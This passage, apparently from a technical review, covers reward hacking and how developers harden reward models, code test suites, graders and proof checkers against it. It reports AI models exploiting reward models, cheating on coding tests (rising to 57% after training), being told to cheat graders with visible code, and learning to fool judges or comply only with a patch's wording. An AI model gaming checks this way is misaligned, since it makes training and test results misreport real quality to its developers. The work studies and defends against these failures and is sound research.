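Adversarial training aims to find a reward model's errors before the main search exploits them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scores above average and a second scores very low. They attacked three leading reward models this way, and people who compared samples of the resulting answers with ordinary ones agreed that the attack had succeeded in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. One reward model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

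Bukharin and colleagues repaired a reward model by adding about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each marking an ordinary answer as better than an attack, and retraining it from scratch. Nobody had to label the pairs, because the method assumes that an answer is bad if the two reward models disagree about it strongly enough. For the attacks, disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with quality as scored by a gold model, which supports this assumption. For ordinary answers the correlation was only −0.05, which is a reason to doubt penalties that lower an answer's score for every small disagreement.

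After two rounds of repair, the attack stopped working. In reinforcement learning on real preference data, policies then stayed ahead of the initial model for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. The full procedure used 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Other exploits may remain, because the attack can't find answers that both reward models overrate. Adding more than about 1,000 of its examples also made the final policy worse, perhaps because the examples were so alike.

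Protection against one kind of attack often doesn't carry over to another. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained a reward model against several attacks at once. They then edited bad answers until these outscored good ones, or inserted irrelevant sentences into good answers to see whether the scores rose.

| Attack | Success before training | Success after training |
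|---|---|---|
| Simple edits to letters and words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Word swaps guided by the reward model's gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Plausible word swaps proposed by a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserting an unrelated sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% |

The training included versions of every attack except the plausible word swaps. Those still succeeded 97% of the time, although they needed 83 editing steps on average instead of 49. These success rates come from a search of up to 512 steps with 256 candidates per step, and reinforcement learning rarely searches so hard around a single answer. When Tamber and colleagues trained policies against the hardened reward models, the policies' answers improved slightly. An AI judge preferred them in about 46% of comparisons, compared with 39% to 43% for policies trained on the ordinary reward model.

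Developers can use exploits to train a detector instead of retraining the reward model on them. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. Its detector uses the reward model's internal features to estimate the probability that an answer is genuine, and training then multiplies the reward by a power of that probability. The reward model scored 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits almost equally, but the detector's estimates averaged 0.89 for the genuine answers and 0.21 for the exploits. If the probability is squared, an answer at 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one at 0.21 keeps 4%.

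On a coding task with tests that could be passed by cheating, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model cheated 4% of the time before reinforcement learning and 57% of the time after ordinary training. Retraining the reward model on the exploits lowered the rate to 32%, and the detector lowered it to 18%. The detector's access to internal features is a likelier reason for its advantage than the one Beigi and colleagues give, which is that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix the policy can eventually get around. They also froze the detector during the final training, so the same objection applies to it. The detector transferred poorly between coding exploits and other kinds, such as flattery.

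*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) ran a much longer contest, with 100 rounds of exploiting and patching in simulated systems of rules, including ones for credit cards and drug patents. The best scores levelled off early, but new loopholes kept accumulating throughout. Many patches banned only the visible form of an exploit, so later exploits used the same mechanism while complying with the wording of the patch.

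### More tests and safer grading

Developers can improve a verifier for code by adding tests. If a wrong program fails on a fraction q of possible inputs, it passes m randomly chosen tests with probability (1 − q)^m. A program that fails on 1% of inputs passes 100 tests 37% of the time and 1,000 tests 0.004% of the time. But one that fails on a single input in a million passes 1,000 tests 99.9% of the time. No finite set of tests excludes every wrong program, because a program can be right on the tested inputs and wrong elsewhere.

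Hiding the tests prevents programs from returning the expected outputs without computing them. But a search that keeps resubmitting until the hidden tests pass will still select programs that pass by luck.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports how often current test suites can accept wrong solutions. A single round of attacks found exploitable tests in 23 of 100 sampled tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 from DeepSWE and 2 of 62 from Terminal-Bench 4.1. But AI models reviewing 1,344 results on DeepSWE's public leaderboard found only 12 wrong passes, so weak tests may do little harm until something searches for their weaknesses.

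Such audits also need checking, because they can count correct patches as exploits. When a model in the audit had to write wrong patches for SWE-bench tasks without seeing the correct patch, 28 of the 91 "exploits" that passed were the correct patch.

An automated attack-and-repair loop can harden many tasks at once. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, the process starts by moving the grader into a separate environment and copying over only the files the agent was supposed to produce. One AI agent, which can see the grader's code, then looks for a way to cheat, and another repairs the grader. A repair counts only if a reviewer approves it, known honest solutions still pass, and a fresh agent can still solve the task. The loop then repeats on the repaired grader.

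GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model, did the hardening. The table shows how the stronger Claude Opus 5 then performed on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, both when it tried to solve them and when it was told to cheat.

| State of the grader | Honest attempts that passed | Successful cheats, grader's code hidden | Successful cheats, grader's code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
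| Separate environment | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds of repair | 92.8% | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 72.9% |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Separation alone stopped more than half of the blind attacks. Repairs helped most against an attacker who could read the grader's code, but that attacker still succeeded in 63% of attempts after 15 rounds. The last ten rounds lowered the success rate of blind attacks by only one percentage point.

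New exploits appeared after repairs. On one software task, the loop kept finding new ways around the latest repair. Opus 5 then failed in all three attempts to cheat on the final version, but succeeded in all three on a version repaired once against a batch of attacks collected in advance.

Repairs can also make a grader reject honest work. Without the checks on repairs, visible-code cheating fell further, to 57.5%, but honest success dropped to 71.2%.

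Some developers now combine these measures during training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes grading patches in a separate environment and deleting later repository history that could reveal the answer. An AI judge also inspected patches that passed the tests, and any it identified as hacks got no reward. Because the judge's decisions affect the reward, a policy can learn to fool the judge as well.

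### Proof checkers and what they leave to people

A proof checker almost never accepts a wrong proof, so its precision ceiling is essentially 100%, and more search can only help. Suppose a search produces a million wrong proofs and one correct one. A proof checker would pass only the correct one, but a judge that accepts one in 10,000 wrong proofs would also pass about 100 wrong ones, which someone would have to sort out.

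Checking proofs by computer makes very large searches practical. Live Science (2026) reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. People could not review up to 880,000 agent-hours of work line by line, but a computer can check the resulting proof.

The weak point is then the formal statement. Someone has to translate the question into the checker's language, and the checker doesn't test whether the translation is faithful. A classic puzzle is to find a box whose edges, face diagonals and central diagonal are all whole numbers. If the formal version doesn't require the edges to be longer than zero, then edges of 3, 4 and 0 are a solution, with face diagonals of 5, 4 and 3 and a central diagonal of 5. A checker would correctly accept this answer because it satisfies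 the formal statement, even though it doesn't solve the original puzzle, and a large search would almost certainly find it.

Small differences in a formal statement can matter even when nobody has made a mistake. OpenAI's theorem shows that fluid speeds can become infinite under a smooth outside force. The same claim without an outside force is a different theorem. Readers have to read the formal statement to know which one the computer checked, but this is usually much less work than reading the proof.

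People can also test a statement by looking for trivial solutions or trying to prove its opposite. *Gaia2* tested its verifier similarly, by altering actions known to be correct and checking whether the verdict changed only when it should.

### A measure the search never uses

To judge a repair, developers need a second measure that the search doesn't use, such as hidden tests, an answer key or ratings from people who didn't label the training data. They can run best-of-N at N = 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, apply the second measure to the winners, and plot it against the proxy. If the proxy keeps rising while the second measure falls, N is too large. Consecutive values of N share some winners, which saves labels. For example, the best of 256 candidates is among the first 64 a quarter of the time.

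This works only if the second measure is separate. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would have missed the false positives they found if they had used the original tests both to select programs and to evaluate them.

In reinforcement learning, the same comparison can show when exploitation begins. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three reference judges rejected. With a weak training judge on medical questions, this share started near 39% and rose by about 25 points during training. Policies of three sizes showed the same pattern. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses tasks with an exact verifier. It trains models against seven deliberately weakened versions of that verifier, such as one that checks only final outcomes and one that relies on an AI judge. The exact verifier also scores every output, so the gap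 between proxy and true reward can be measured at each step.

A held-out measure becomes less reliable as people use it to make choices. Suppose a team evaluates 20 versions of a model on 400 held-out questions and keeps the best. If every version has a true accuracy of 50%, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will average 54.7%, and the highest of 100 would average 56.3%. The overstatement is smaller when the versions make similar mistakes, but the measure has still become part of the search. In adaptive data analysis, earlier results influence what an analyst tries next, and Liu and colleagues compare this to the feedback between a learned reward and the policy that optimises it.

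New questions remove this kind of luck but not a systematic flaw in the measure. If a held-out judge overrates long answers and a team keeps choosing the model versions that the judge scores highest, the chosen models will tend to write longer answers, and the judge will overrate their answers to new questions too. The team then needs a different kind of measure, which it should use rarely and keep out of training decisions.

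### Errors in human judgement

People write the tests, formal statements and preference labels, so their errors limit every method here. Random errors mostly increase the number of labels needed. If raters reverse a quarter of their choices at random, a 60–40 preference looks like 55–45, and it takes about four times as many labels to distinguish it from an even split.

More labels don't correct a systematic error. If raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula scores the wrong answer 0.41 points higher, and further labels only make that estimate more precise. Relabelling may concentrate such errors, because in each round raters see the answers that looked best according to earlier labels.

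Wolf and colleagues used a gold model to provide the labels, so their four rounds show how well relabelling works when the labels are right by definition. With human raters, a held-out set labelled by the same people would contain the same systematic errors, so detecting those errors requires a known answer or an expert with enough time to check the work.
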